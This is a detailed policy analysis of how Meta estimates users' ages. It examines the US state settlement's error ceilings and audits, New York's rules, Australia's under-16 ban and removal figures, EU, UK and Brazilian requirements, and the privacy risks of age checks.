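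Meta can assess someone's age without asking for a selfie. It could run its behavioural model on the 34-year-old teacher's account, correctly conclude that she is an adult, and never contact her. EFF suggests that Meta might also rely on facts such as a Facebook account being more than 18 years old, but any such method would have to meet the settlement's accuracy standards. If Meta's own methods aren't accurate enough, it will have to ask more people for a selfie or an ID.

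Meta must give new users default protections until it has assessed their age. EFF also describes a rule that gives new users two weeks to submit to age estimation. After that, Meta must treat anyone who hasn't done so as a teenager, even if they claim to be an adult.

The clause that EFF quotes is less strict than that summary. Once an account is 14 days old, Meta must treat a user whose age it hasn't assessed as a teenager, whatever their stated age, except that those who say they are 18 or over get the protections listed in another part of the section. Someone who claims to be 25 will therefore have some restrictions, but not necessarily all those that apply to a 15-year-old. The clause also doesn't require users to submit anything, and Meta doesn't need to ask them to if it can estimate their age accurately enough from two weeks of activity.

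It is less clear how Meta must treat someone who has used Instagram since 2012 if it can't assess their age in the background. EFF thinks Meta would probably have to treat such users as teenagers too if they refused an age check. The words "fourteen (14) days or more after creating" an account support that reading, since they fit old accounts as well as recent ones. But the clause that introduces the default protections mentions only new users.

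Meta must also limit how many times a person can attempt a check and look for people who have cheated on one. If a user's behaviour suggests they are a teenager who got past an earlier check, Meta must ask for another and treat them as a teenager if they refuse. This rule is meant for people like the 15-year-old who used her sister's face, but it could also apply to the teacher if Meta wrongly decides she cheated.

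### How many teenagers Meta may miss

The settlement sets upper limits on the U18 False Positive Rate, the share of users aged 13 to 17 whom an age-check method wrongly classifies as 18 or older.

| Method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | August 2027 | 3% (30 missed per 1,000) | 10% (100 per 1,000) |
| Meta's own | August 2027 | 7% (70 per 1,000) | 14% (140 per 1,000) |
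| Meta's own | August 2028 | 5% (50 per 1,000) | 10% (100 per 1,000) |

EFF writes in its summary that, within two years, both kinds of method must miss no more than 3% of the younger group. The text it quotes is looser, because it allows Meta's own methods to still miss up to 5% of that group.

The rate excludes teenagers who trick the method. Suppose a selfie check misjudges 20 of 1,000 teenagers aged 13 to 15, and another 100 pass by using an older sibling's face. The reported rate would be about 2%, well below the ceiling, even though 120 had passed as adults.

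The ceilings also apply to each method separately. If Meta lets people who fail one check try another, a teenager needs to get past only one of them. Two checks that each miss 3% of teenagers would together miss about 6% if their errors were independent. Later monitoring might find some of those teenagers, but the ceilings don't account for that.

Depending on how testers measure it, the rate may not reflect how often the system misses teenagers with adult birth dates. The definition covers all users aged 13 to 17, most of whom have probably given their real age. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 gave their real birth date and 100 registered as adults. If testers let Meta count the 900 as correctly identified because of their stated age, the system could miss all of the other 100 and still meet the 10% ceiling. To avoid this, testers would have to test the method without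 the birth date or report a separate rate for users who gave a false one.

### No limit on misplaced adults

EFF found no limit on how often Meta may mistake adults for teenagers. Meta can therefore meet the settlement's limits by making its system stricter with everyone who looks or acts young. For example, with an age threshold of 25, Yoti's selfie software would have met the 10% limit for ages 16 and 17 in the NIST results, but it would also have stopped about nine in ten 18-year-olds.

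The earlier bell-curve model of age estimates gives a similar result for behavioural estimates. In that model, Meta could meet its first-year ceiling for ages 16 and 17 by moving everyone with an estimated age under about 19¼ into Teen Accounts, but this would misplace about 65% of people aged 18½. To meet the second-year ceiling with the same software, Meta would have to raise the cut-off to about 19⅔, which would misplace 72% of people aged 18½. More accurate software could reduce both errors, but raising the cut-off is easier.

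Meta has a commercial reason to avoid wrongly placing adults in Teen Accounts, since people in restricted accounts will spend less time on its apps. That incentive may prevent the worst outcomes, but it can't replace an error limit that someone checks.

Under the settlement, Meta must give adults wrongly placed in teen accounts a clear and conspicuous way to appeal, decide each appeal in a timely manner and give the basis for its decision. The clause sets no deadline in days and makes no provision for people without an ID.

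### Who checks Meta's figures

An accredited outside organisation must test every age assurance method each year. Meta is presumed to meet the accuracy standards if it uses a commercial method with a current certificate, runs it as tested and gives the testers complete information. The presumption does not cover Meta's own methods. ComplexDiscovery points out that this could make a commercial method attractive to Meta even though the accuracy ceiling for ages 13 to 15 is stricter.

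A separate independent auditor checks whether Meta follows the agreement. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and staff communications, and reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general from both parties. The work was due to start two months after the settlement took effect, in late October 2026. It ends 120 days after the fifth final report, so the states will probably have no auditor for much of the second half of the ten years.

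The public will see summaries of the auditor's findings, according to JURIST. The summaries could include the error rates that Meta has not published, but JURIST does not report whether they must. Figures showing whether Meta met the first ceilings are unlikely before late 2027, because the ceilings don't apply until August of that year.

The settlement also prohibits Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A statement like Mosseri's retention figure for Take a Break could now bring Meta back to court.

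### The under-13 model

Meta also agreed to develop a model that predicts which users are under 13. To train and test it, Meta needs data about children it knows are that young. But the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law, generally requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Meta could therefore break this law while building the model.

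The 51 attorneys general dealt with this by giving up past and future claims against Meta, under COPPA or similar state laws, over data that it keeps solely to improve how it finds and removes under-13s. The release does not cover data that Meta uses for advertising, marketing or deciding what to recommend. It also doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency that is COPPA's main enforcer.

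Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on this release and on the Federal Trade Commission keeping its current policy on enforcing COPPA. If the commission withdrew that policy, Meta could argue that it no longer had to develop the model.

ComplexDiscovery sets out the schedule over three years.

- **By August 2027.** Meta must develop, train and first test a prototype, then report to the auditor how it compares with the company's existing methods. Meta must also use its best efforts to match the lowest false positive rate of any qualifying commercial method. By analogy with the U18 rate, this presumably means the share of under-13s that the model takes for older users.
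- **In the second year.** Meta must set itself a reasonably achievable target for enforcement against under-13 accounts, use the model across all accounts to help reach it, and explain any shortfall to the auditor.
- **In the third year.** Meta sets a new target and repeats the process.

Each year, Meta must certify how many under-13 accounts it has acted against, and the auditor must check the count. Meta chooses its own targets, so hitting them will prove little unless the auditor also finds out how many of the removed users were under 13.

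Lawyers disagree about the settlement. Philip Yannella, a privacy lawyer at Blank Rome, told TechCrunch that such limits on the use of data were typical in privacy compliance. According to ComplexDiscovery, Peter Jackson of Greenberg Glusker thought the age assurance terms showed signs of "a heavy, and perhaps hasty, negotiation".

### Time limits, and why rivals matter

In the settling states, the age check will determine whose time on the apps is limited. Meta has six months from the effective date, until late February 2027, to make the main product changes. Users under 18 will then be limited to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, and only a parent can lift the limit. Teenagers can't double their time by opening a second account if Meta detects it. Messages and videos at least 22 minutes long don't count towards the limit.

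The apps will also block teenagers from midnight to 6 am, except for messaging. Meta must mute most notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, and from 8 am to 3 pm on school days. Teenagers will get a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use and a pause after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. Meta must also hide like counts by default, block cosmetic surgery filters, offer a feed without personalised recommendations, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours.

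These rules make both kinds of age error more serious. A teenager whom the checks miss keeps unlimited access at night, and an adult wrongly placed in a Teen Account can be locked out after two hours. The 34-year-old teacher would have to appeal, because she can't realistically ask a parent to lift the limit. The rules also give a 15-year-old a stronger reason to enter a false birth date than the 60-minute reminder did, because she can't dismiss the two-hour limit.

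Meta's commitment to the daily limit and night block lasts five years at first. If its rivals adopt similar rules, the commitment extends to ten years, the night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am, and the limit falls to one hour per app. A teenager who uses only Instagram would then lose half her allowance, while one who divides her time equally between Instagram and Facebook could still spend two hours a day on them.

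The agreement names Snap, TikTok and YouTube as the rivals, and the condition can also cover new companies that grow large enough. Each must accept equivalent time limits and age assurance for users aged 13 to 17 that is no less restrictive than Meta's, along with independent auditing for at least five years. They can meet the condition through a binding commitment, because a law requires it, or by making the changes voluntarily and having an auditor confirm them.

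Meta explains that, in addition to these changes, YouTube and TikTok must each pay a matching amount for the states to receive the other $5.3 billion from Meta. Half of that sum is tied to each company. Meta does not mention Snap here, probably because the payment condition covers only companies with annual profits above $10 billion.

Calvert argues that the arrangement gives YouTube and TikTok a way to avoid future lawsuits by the states. It also gives the states a financial reason to pursue those companies, since a deal with them would bring in more money from Meta. Meta would pay more if its rivals joined, but it would no longer be the only large platform sending teenagers away after two hours. Julie Scelfo, founder of the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino that Meta's appeal to its rivals was about market share. She may be right about the motive, but Meta also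 has a reasonable practical argument. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a limit on one company's apps may do little for her sleep.

### New York's limits by age

New York joined the settlement but has also written its own accuracy rules under a 2024 law, the SAFE for Kids Act. Without parental consent, the law restricts personalised feeds for users under 18, as well as notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 am. The state's attorney general published the final rules in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. Meta will probably have to meet both the settlement's limits and the state's in New York.

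Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the maximum share of minors at each age that an age assurance method may wrongly accept as adults. The table compares these limits with the settlement's.

| True age | New York | Settlement, commercial methods | Settlement, Meta's own methods from year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | No U18 ceiling | No U18 ceiling |
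| 8 to 12 | 1% | No U18 ceiling | No U18 ceiling |
| 13 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 14 and 15 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 16 | 8% | 10% for ages 16 and 17 together | 10% for ages 16 and 17 together |
| 17 | 15% | 10% for ages 16 and 17 together | 10% for ages 16 and 17 together |

New York allows far fewer errors for younger teenagers. For equal numbers of 16- and 17-year-olds, its limits average 11.5%, slightly looser than the settlement's 10%. But because the settlement's limit is a combined figure, it could allow a high error rate among 17-year-olds. A method that missed 4% of 16-year-olds and 16% of 17-year-olds would meet the settlement's limit but exceed New York's limit for age 17.

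ComplexDiscovery points out that the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. The settlement excludes teenagers who trick the method, while New York's basic rate excludes people who refuse to give data or get an inconclusive result. New York also applies the same limits again with inconclusive results included, and requires methods to detect at least 98% of attempts to trick them.

How hard the 98% figure is to meet depends on which tricks the testers try. A method might detect every printed photograph that a teenager holds up to the camera but miss every case in which an older sister takes the check instead. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* therefore recommends that regulators, instead of setting a single percentage, require companies to deal with the most common tricks.

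New York doesn't limit the share of misplaced adults either. It requires testers to measure that share, but the test reports don't have to be public. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that without a limit, companies have an incentive to choose methods that wrongly reject more adults. It also wants tests of the whole system, because methods that each pass on their own can still produce poor results together. Both criticisms also apply to Meta's settlement.

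New York's rules make more allowance for people without documents. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, companies must offer at least one method of age assurance, and one of appeal, that does not require a government ID. If every method a company offers is inconclusive, the company may presume that the user is an adult unless it knows otherwise. An 18-year-old without a government ID therefore has a better chance of being treated as an adult under New York's rules than under an appeal that accepts only a selfie or an ID.

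### Was it a good deal?

The attorneys general who signed the settlement defend it as a large and quick improvement. Rob Bonta of California stressed that Meta would make the changes within months. The South Carolina Attorney General (2026) acknowledged that the settlement could not undo past harm but called it a strong step towards protecting the next generation. Yannella, the Blank Rome lawyer, also told Gioino that a good measure should not be rejected because it is imperfect.

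Campaigners for children welcomed the night block but wanted Meta to do more. Fairplay was disappointed that Meta did not have to turn off recommendation algorithms by default, and thought the deal relied too much on parents and on reminders to take a break. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called the deal "real progress" but told Gioino that it lacked two protections his state had won in court: a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors, and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages.

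Others object that the settlement does not change Meta's business model. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp argues that Meta will still profit from young people's attention because it sells advertising. Scelfo considers the payment, roughly 1% of Meta's market value, inadequate.

Digital rights groups think the settlement restricts too much. Besides its privacy objections, EFF warns that states could enforce the content rules in ways that make Meta hide posts about sexuality or reproductive health from teenagers. Meta has already used one of the policies covered by the settlement to remove information about abortion medication. Calvert notes another criticism, that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, if a law imposed them instead of Meta agreeing to them.

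Many of these disagreements are about what teenagers should be able to do online, and better age estimates can't settle them. The lack of a limit on how many adults are wrongly placed in Teen Accounts is a clearer defect. The states could have added one without weakening any protection for teenagers, though Meta would then have needed more accurate methods to meet both limits.

### The settlement does not require the worldwide rollout

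The duty to assess users' ages and the accuracy ceilings apply only to people in the settling states, so the agreement doesn't require Meta to assess the age of a user in Florida or Kenya. Meta linked the November expansion to the settlement, but in May, more than three months before the judgment, it had already said it aimed to cover Instagram globally in 2026. The settlement may have given Meta another reason to improve the system, but it can't explain the original plan.

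Users outside the US may benefit if Meta runs the same improved model everywhere, but the model could miss 5% of 14-year-olds in Ohio and 30% in Indonesia without Meta violating the settlement.

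## How do laws outside the United States shape the checks?

Laws outside the United States mainly affect what Meta must do after it estimates someone's age. If the software estimates that a user is 15, Meta closes the account in Australia, must link it to a parent's account in Brazil, and applies the Teen Account settings in most other countries. The table combines Meta's rules with the main legal requirements in each place and assumes the user does not appeal.

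| Place | Judged to be 12 | Judged to be 15 | Judged to be 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Loses the account | Loses the account | Teen Account |
| Brazil | Loses the account | Teen Account, linked to a parent's account | Teen Account |
| UK, and EU countries without a higher minimum age | Loses the account | Teen Account | Teen Account |
| US states in the settlement | Loses the account | Teen Account, with a two-hour daily limit by late February 2027 | Teen Account, with the same limit |

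### What "reasonable steps" means in Australia

Australia's law makes platforms solely responsible for keeping under-16s from holding accounts. Neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*.

The platforms must take "reasonable steps", and the law has no equivalent of the error ceilings in the US settlement. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, says that the regulator looks at a platform's systems and processes as a whole, and that a court would ultimately decide what was reasonable. A platform could therefore comply while some 14-year-olds still had accounts, or remove a million accounts and still break the law because its systems let children straight back in.

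The regulator recommends a series of checks, which it calls a waterfall. A platform might start with the stated age and a behavioural estimate, ask a suspected 15-year-old for a selfie, and move on to a bank or ID check if it still had doubts. eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* adds that platforms don't have to verify every Australian's age. They also can't force anyone to use a government ID, and must always offer a reasonable alternative. In Australia, the Yoti selfie therefore helps Meta meet the requirement for an alternative to ID, even though facial age estimation is least reliable for people close to the age limit.

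The law also gives Meta's software a second difficult boundary, between 15 and 16, besides the one at 18.

### How many accounts Meta has removed

The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reported on 6 December that Meta had removed access to 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts since Australia's ban began. That total has doubled since June.

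Meta has released figures three times, so readers can work out when it removed the accounts. The first row below comes from Capital Brief's *Meta removes over 544,000 underage accounts under Australia’s social media ban* and excludes about 40,000 Threads accounts, which the later totals don't cover. The others follow from the June figures in PPC Land's *Meta blocks 756,000 under-16 accounts in Australia in seven months* (2026) and the November figures in GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026).

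| Period | Instagram | Facebook | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 11 December 2025 | 331,000 | 173,000 | 504,000 | |
| Rest of December to June 2026 | 131,000 | 121,000 | 252,000 | About 38,000 |
| July to November 2026 | 597,000 | 183,000 | 780,000 | 156,000 |
| All | 1,059,000 | 477,000 | 1,536,000 | |

Meta removed accounts about four times as fast after June as in the months before. It attributes the increase to more proactive AI detection, easier reporting for parents and better blocking of repeat sign-ups. When Meta described its compliance in August, it also listed a 16+ rating in Apple's app store and an education campaign that reached about 1.3 million people. Apple's age signal can't explain much of the increase, because Meta didn't announce that it had begun using the signal until 9 November.

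The faster pace could mean the software had become better at finding children. Meta could also have lowered its threshold and removed more people aged 16 or over by mistake, or it could have removed some children two or three times as they opened new accounts. The figures don't show which of these happened, because Meta published neither an error rate nor the number of people behind the accounts.

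Evidence about wrongly removed accounts is limited. In March, before Meta sped up its removals, eSafety wrote that some people had complained about platforms blocking users aged 16 or over, but that the problem did not seem widespread on any platform.

### How many under-16s are still there

The regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the ban, and again in March and April 2026. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. GeekRadar reports that the share who used a restricted platform, with or without their own account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

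The first pair of figures is the better measure of how well the platforms are complying, because the law covers accounts. A child who watches a public YouTube video without logging in breaks no rule. Still, people often quote the second pair as proof that the ban has failed. Dad, for example, cites the finding that more than eight in ten were still using social media.

An earlier survey of 898 parents found a larger fall in the share of children with an account, from 49.7% to 31.3%. Among parents whose child had used Instagram before the ban, 69.1% said the child still had an account there, and 63.6% said the same of Facebook. The two surveys covered slightly different ages. Parents may also know less than they think, since the share who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the ban began.

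Half of the children who still had an account (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. eSafety blames the platforms' poor use of age checks more than children's clever evasion.

That is probably right, but "not yet asked" can also result from a failure of the technology. A 14-year-old whom a behavioural model misses would truthfully say that nobody had asked her age.

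All these surveys predate Meta's faster removals, so Instagram may now have fewer under-16s than it did in April. The regulator surveyed families again in June and July and planned another round for the end of 2026.

In January, Meta urged Australia to rethink its social media ban, according to Business Recorder's *Meta urges Australia to change teen social media ban* (2026). It warned that the ban could cut vulnerable teenagers off from online communities and push others towards less regulated services. There are early signs of such a shift. The share of children using the photo app BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, and the share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. But Reddit, one of the restricted platforms, also gained young users. Most children (65.4%) said the ban had not affected them, and school representatives told the regulator that they hadn't seen the harm to vulnerable children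 that some people had feared over the summer break.

### What the regulator objects to

eSafety is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its March update describes poor practices without naming the platforms responsible, so it can't tell us which of them Meta used.

One platform invited users who had given an age under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered it wrongly. Some had, but the check also let children who had given their real age keep their accounts if the software overestimated it. The regulator gives the example of Jackie, a 14-year-old who stated her age correctly. She takes the check, the software estimates from her face that she is 16, and she keeps her account.

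Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five. When a parent reported a child who had passed a selfie check, some platforms let the child take the same check again. The regulator wants a stronger check at that point, which would address the case of a 15-year-old who used her sister's face.

Behavioural models on other platforms took months to flag an account with confidence. That delay matters more under a ban than for Teen Accounts, because a 15-year-old may turn 16 before her account is flagged.

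The regulator had hoped to decide on at least some enforcement action by mid-2026. On 20 October, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (The News International, 2026) attributes the plan to Anika Wells, the communications minister. The investigations were still open on 6 December, according to a Guardian report cited by GeekRadar.

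News reports give different figures for the maximum fine. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), an Associated Press report from 3 November, gave A$49.5 million. A day later, Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) gave exactly double that, A$99 million (about US$69 million). In June, ABC News' *Australia to double potential fines for Facebook and Instagram* (2026) had reported a plan to double the fines, so Reuters may have used the new maximum and the Associated Press the old one. It is unclear which would apply to Meta's conduct so far.

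### The High Court challenge

On 3 and 4 November 2026, Australia's highest court heard two challenges to the ban. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group based in Sydney, argues that the law takes away young people's freedom of political communication, which the courts have found to be implied in the constitution. Reddit makes a similar argument, raises privacy concerns, and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

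Stephen Lloyd, for the government, replied that the burden on political speech was "indirect and modest". He argued that children can still see some content without an account and that the law does not favour any political view. He also told the judges it was unclear whether under-16s remained online because age checks were weak or because platforms had failed to use them properly. The reason will matter again if the government sues Meta, since a platform that used the best available technology and still missed children could more credibly claim to have taken reasonable steps.

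The seven judges adjourned without setting a date for a ruling, and none had been reported by early December. If they strike down the whole law, Meta will no longer have to close 15-year-olds' accounts in Australia and could give them Teen Accounts, as it does in Canada. If Reddit wins only on how the law categorizes Reddit, Instagram's obligations will stay the same.

### The European Union's case about under-13s

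The European Commission has put pressure on a different part of Meta's system, how it keeps out children under 13. In April 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta on this issue under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The law does not set a minimum age for social media, so the case depends largely on whether Meta does enough to enforce the minimum age in its own terms.

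Before the Commission makes a final decision on its preliminary findings, Meta can examine the evidence, respond in writing and offer commitments to settle the case. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Even the higher Australian maximum is far smaller, so the EU has much more financial leverage over Meta than Australia does, although Australia's rule is stricter.

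Meta's May post on extending the search for teenagers to the EU came within weeks of the Commission's findings. Although the timing suggests a response, Meta had probably planned the rollout before the findings came out, because preparing it for 27 countries and more than 20 languages takes longer than a few weeks. Only the post's measures against under-13s deal directly with the Commission's concern, since moving teenagers into Teen Accounts does nothing about younger children.

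A higher minimum age could change the checks much more. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for an EU-wide minimum of 16, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution is not binding. If it became law as written, Meta would have to estimate who was under 16 and establish that the adult giving consent was the child's parent. Individual countries are already going further. Greece has a new law banning social media for under-15s, according to a link in Reuters' coverage of the Australian hearing. The ban would require Meta to tell 14-year-olds from 15-year-olds there.

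### The UK, Brazil and other countries

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform that uses age checks to keep out younger children must explain how the checks work and apply them consistently. Platforms must also protect under-18s from harmful content, such as posts encouraging suicide. Where the law demands a highly effective age check, Ofcom, the regulator, does not accept a typed birth date. Meta can therefore face a legal problem if it mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult and she then sees material that the law is meant to keep from her.

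The day after the US settlement, Holt (2026) reported in *Meta's Latest Teen Safety Commitments Are US-Only (For Now)* that the British government also wanted time limits for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. If the UK imposed them, Meta would need its age checks to decide whose time to limit, as it will in the United States.

Brazil's law on protecting children online, called the Digital ECA, took effect in March 2026 and requires social media accounts of children up to 16 to be linked to a parent's or guardian's account. Meta therefore has to identify the right adult as well as the teenager, and an age estimate can't show who that adult is. In most countries, a 15-year-old can stay in a Teen Account for years without a parent setting up supervision.

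Indonesia began restricting under-16 accounts in March 2026 on platforms its government considers high-risk, and New Zealand's government proposed a ban for under-16s in August, according to Dad. In Reuters' *Meta settlement opens new front in global fight over social media harm* (2026), Wells said more than 20 countries were joining Australia. Her count presumably includes countries still preparing a law, so it does not mean that Meta must close 15-year-olds' accounts in 20 countries today.

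Meta can train one model to estimate ages everywhere, but it needs a separate threshold for each age limit these laws set, and a model tested at 18 may perform worse at 15 or 16. Meta must also know where a user lives. A 15-year-old in Sydney who appears to be in Auckland might keep her account even if Meta estimates her age correctly.

### The two-tier objection

The US settlement created a different kind of inequality, because its strictest limits apply only in the United States. Two days after the deal, the Oversight Board warned of "a hierarchy of safety based on geography" in *Teen Safety Online cannot become a Two-Tier System* (2026). Most of Meta's young users live outside the United States, and American courts may never consider their experiences.

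The board also warned Meta against copying the American rules everywhere without studying their effects, because users in poorer countries would once again receive policies written for somewhere else. A rule that protects a teenager in Los Angeles might reduce a teenager's privacy or access to information in Lahore. The board therefore asked for independent assessments involving parents and young people from around the world before companies decide which protections to extend.

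Dad wants Meta to move faster. About 22 million people aged 13 to 17 live in the United States, while Meta says it has put hundreds of millions of teenagers into Teen Accounts. Her organisation runs a helpline in Pakistan, where girls call about blackmail and edited images. She made three demands:

- Meta should give every teenager the same defaults on the same timetable.
- It should publish the auditor's findings for each country.
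- It should spend some of the money on language coverage and on services such as helplines.

She also argues that this would serve Meta's interests. TikTok and YouTube are growing in places like Jakarta and Lagos rather than Ohio, so a worldwide standard would put more pressure on them. Governments would also find it harder to justify banning a company that had already changed its product. She sees the alternative as a patchwork of national age checks tied to government identity systems, in countries where the state may use them to watch its citizens.

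Dad quotes Meta as saying that a safe experience for teenagers is an absolute imperative and that the US framework works only if the whole industry joins. The second point gives Meta a reason to delay the strictest limits until its rivals accept them, since teenagers can switch apps. But Meta accepted a two-hour limit in the United States before TikTok or YouTube had agreed to anything, so the argument doesn't explain why teenagers in Pakistan should have to wait.

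The November expansion only partly meets the first demand, because the two-hour limit and the night-time block still apply only in the United States. Press reports of the announcement mention no audit results by country and no new money for helplines or languages.

The board's warning about exporting rules also applies to the expansion, since Meta has published no evidence that the system works equally well everywhere. Estimating age from behaviour avoids the government identity checks that worry Dad, although some adults who appeal may still have to send an ID.

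### Why did Meta go worldwide?

Meta says it expanded the system because it had worked well in the earlier countries. It has documented how many accounts it moved there, but not how many of those decisions were right. Good results would also explain only why Meta was able to expand. Meta would still need a reason to restrict users who bring in advertising money.

Meta announced its original plan in May, before the settlement, so the settlement cannot explain it. By then, American states had been suing for more than two years, Australia's ban and Brazil's law were in force, and the Commission had issued its findings. It is reasonable to infer that these legal pressures together influenced the plan, but no public document shows that any one of them caused it.

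The rollout roughly followed the places where Meta faced lawsuits or new laws, but this is limited evidence that legal pressure determined the order, because a company that tested its software in English first might have chosen a similar one. Indonesia also doesn't fit the legal explanation well, since its restrictions began in March 2026 but it was not among the countries Meta named in May.

Meta may also hope to prevent stricter laws. It has openly opposed Australia's ban, and a working age detection system would help it argue that governments can protect 15-year-olds without closing their accounts. Dad thinks this argument could succeed, but she was advising Meta, not describing its plans, and the motive remains an inference. The strategy could also backfire. After the settlement, Wells said social media companies "have the tools at their disposal" to protect young people and had chosen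 not to use them. Meta will find it harder to tell her that it can't find the remaining under-16s in Australia the better its age detection appears to work.

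## What do the checks cost in privacy, and would app-store checks cost less?

Meta can't look for teenagers among its declared adults without assessing the adults too. In the earlier example of 100 million accounts, the software analyses 95 million adults to find 5 million teenagers. Most of these adults lose little privacy, because Meta already has the information and never contacts them. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can lose much more, since they may have to send a selfie or a passport to get their settings back.

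Meta would prefer that Apple and Google establish users' ages and pass them to apps. Whether that would be more private than Meta's own checks depends on how the app store learns the age. If a parent enters it, apps receive very little data, but this misses teenagers whose parents never set it up. If the store must verify everyone's age, adults may have to prove theirs even to download a weather app. Either way, Meta expects to keep estimating ages as a backup.

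### What the software adds to Meta's records

Meta already had the likes, friendships and comments that the software uses, but the age estimate is new data. Under the US settlement, Meta must delete data that it collects solely for age checks, with some exceptions, but ComplexDiscovery points out that this rule doesn't cover the result of a check. Meta can therefore delete a selfie and keep the resulting "teen" or "adult" label. The rule probably doesn't cover a user's likes either, because Meta also collects those for other purposes.

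Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, adds that the settlement sets no new limits on how much data Meta collects about teenagers. Most of the settling states also lack a comprehensive privacy law that could limit that collection.

### What civil-liberties groups object to

EFF has the broadest objections. It argues that the states should have pressed Meta to collect less data, but that the settlement requires Meta to collect, analyse and keep more data about teenagers. It also objects to the continued monitoring of users whom Meta has already assessed as adults.

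EFF also warns that the extra data will expose users to breaches and government requests. The settlement doesn't stop states from using the data in other investigations, which could include criminal cases about abortion or gender-affirming care. An investigator would learn little from an age label alone, and the posts and messages that could matter more were already on Meta's servers. An ID attached to an anonymous account would reveal more because it gives the owner's name.

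Anonymous users therefore have the most to lose from a wrong estimate. Suppose a woman uses Instagram under a false name to talk to others about leaving a violent husband. If the software estimates her age as 17, she has to show her face or ID, or accept a Teen Account. In the settling states, a Teen Account will soon include a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift.

EFF's remaining objection is about what teenagers can read and say. Meta has applied its nudity rules inconsistently, including to posts about breast cancer and testicular self-examination, and more harshly to gay and lesbian content than to straight content. A teenager in the settling states can loosen many of the limits only by linking the account to a parent's, which lets the parent see the usernames of the teenager's connections and of people who message the teenager. If a gay 16-year-old hasn't told his parents,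 those usernames could reveal that he is gay. This objection applies to Teen Accounts themselves, so it would remain even if the age check were perfectly accurate and collected no data.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, another US digital rights group, has focused on the conditions any age check should meet. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Samir Jain, the group's vice president of policy, responded that such requirements still raised serious concerns about privacy and free expression. If states went ahead, he wanted the tools to be accurate and to limit how much personal information companies collect, share and keep. By that standard, Meta's missing error rates are also a privacy problem, because adults mistaken for teenagers may have to send in a document.

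EPIC, a US privacy research group, accepts age checks more readily. It has long supported checks that use little data and delete it promptly, because children and adults sometimes need different treatment online. It welcomed the settlement's security rules, its yearly audits and its requirement that the systems work for diverse groups of people.

EPIC mainly objects that Meta can still use behavioural data to keep people on its apps. EPIC's model law would by default let platforms shape a feed only with preferences that users themselves have expressed. A company following that rule would have less reason to record how long someone lingers on a post, which Ortutay lists as a clue to age.

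### How the Discord breach happened

Appealing an age decision can expose a person's identity documents. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, announced that an attacker had gained access to data held by an outside company that handled its customer support. The attacker may have obtained about 70,000 users' government ID photos, which the support company had used to review appeals about users' ages.

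Those users were in much the same position as an adult who fails Instagram's selfie check and sends an ID instead. An age check that asks very few people for a document can still produce a collection of passports from the people it got wrong. The thieves didn't have to break into Discord's own systems, so each additional company that handles the IDs is another possible target.

Deleting IDs quickly limits how many a thief can take. If Meta mistakes 1.9 million adults for teenagers over a year, as in the earlier example, and one in ten of them sends an ID, it would receive about 520 IDs a day. Keeping each for 30 days, as EFF reports Meta does, would leave about 15,600 on file at once. Keeping them for a year would leave 190,000. Yoti promises to delete its copies immediately, which should leave almost nothing to steal at any one time, but an intruder who went unnoticed for weeks could still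 copy new IDs as they arrived.

The Discord case is weaker evidence against estimating age from behaviour, which doesn't require a document. But it is a good reason to keep the number of people who have to appeal as low as possible, and to let them appeal without an ID.

### Do the replies hold up?

Gioino (2026) writes in *Social media companies are fighting the ‘age verification trap’* that companies have to know which users are children, but that collecting biometric data from children to find out can violate their privacy rights. Supporters of behavioural estimates can reply that these avoid most of this conflict because few people have to show a face or a document.

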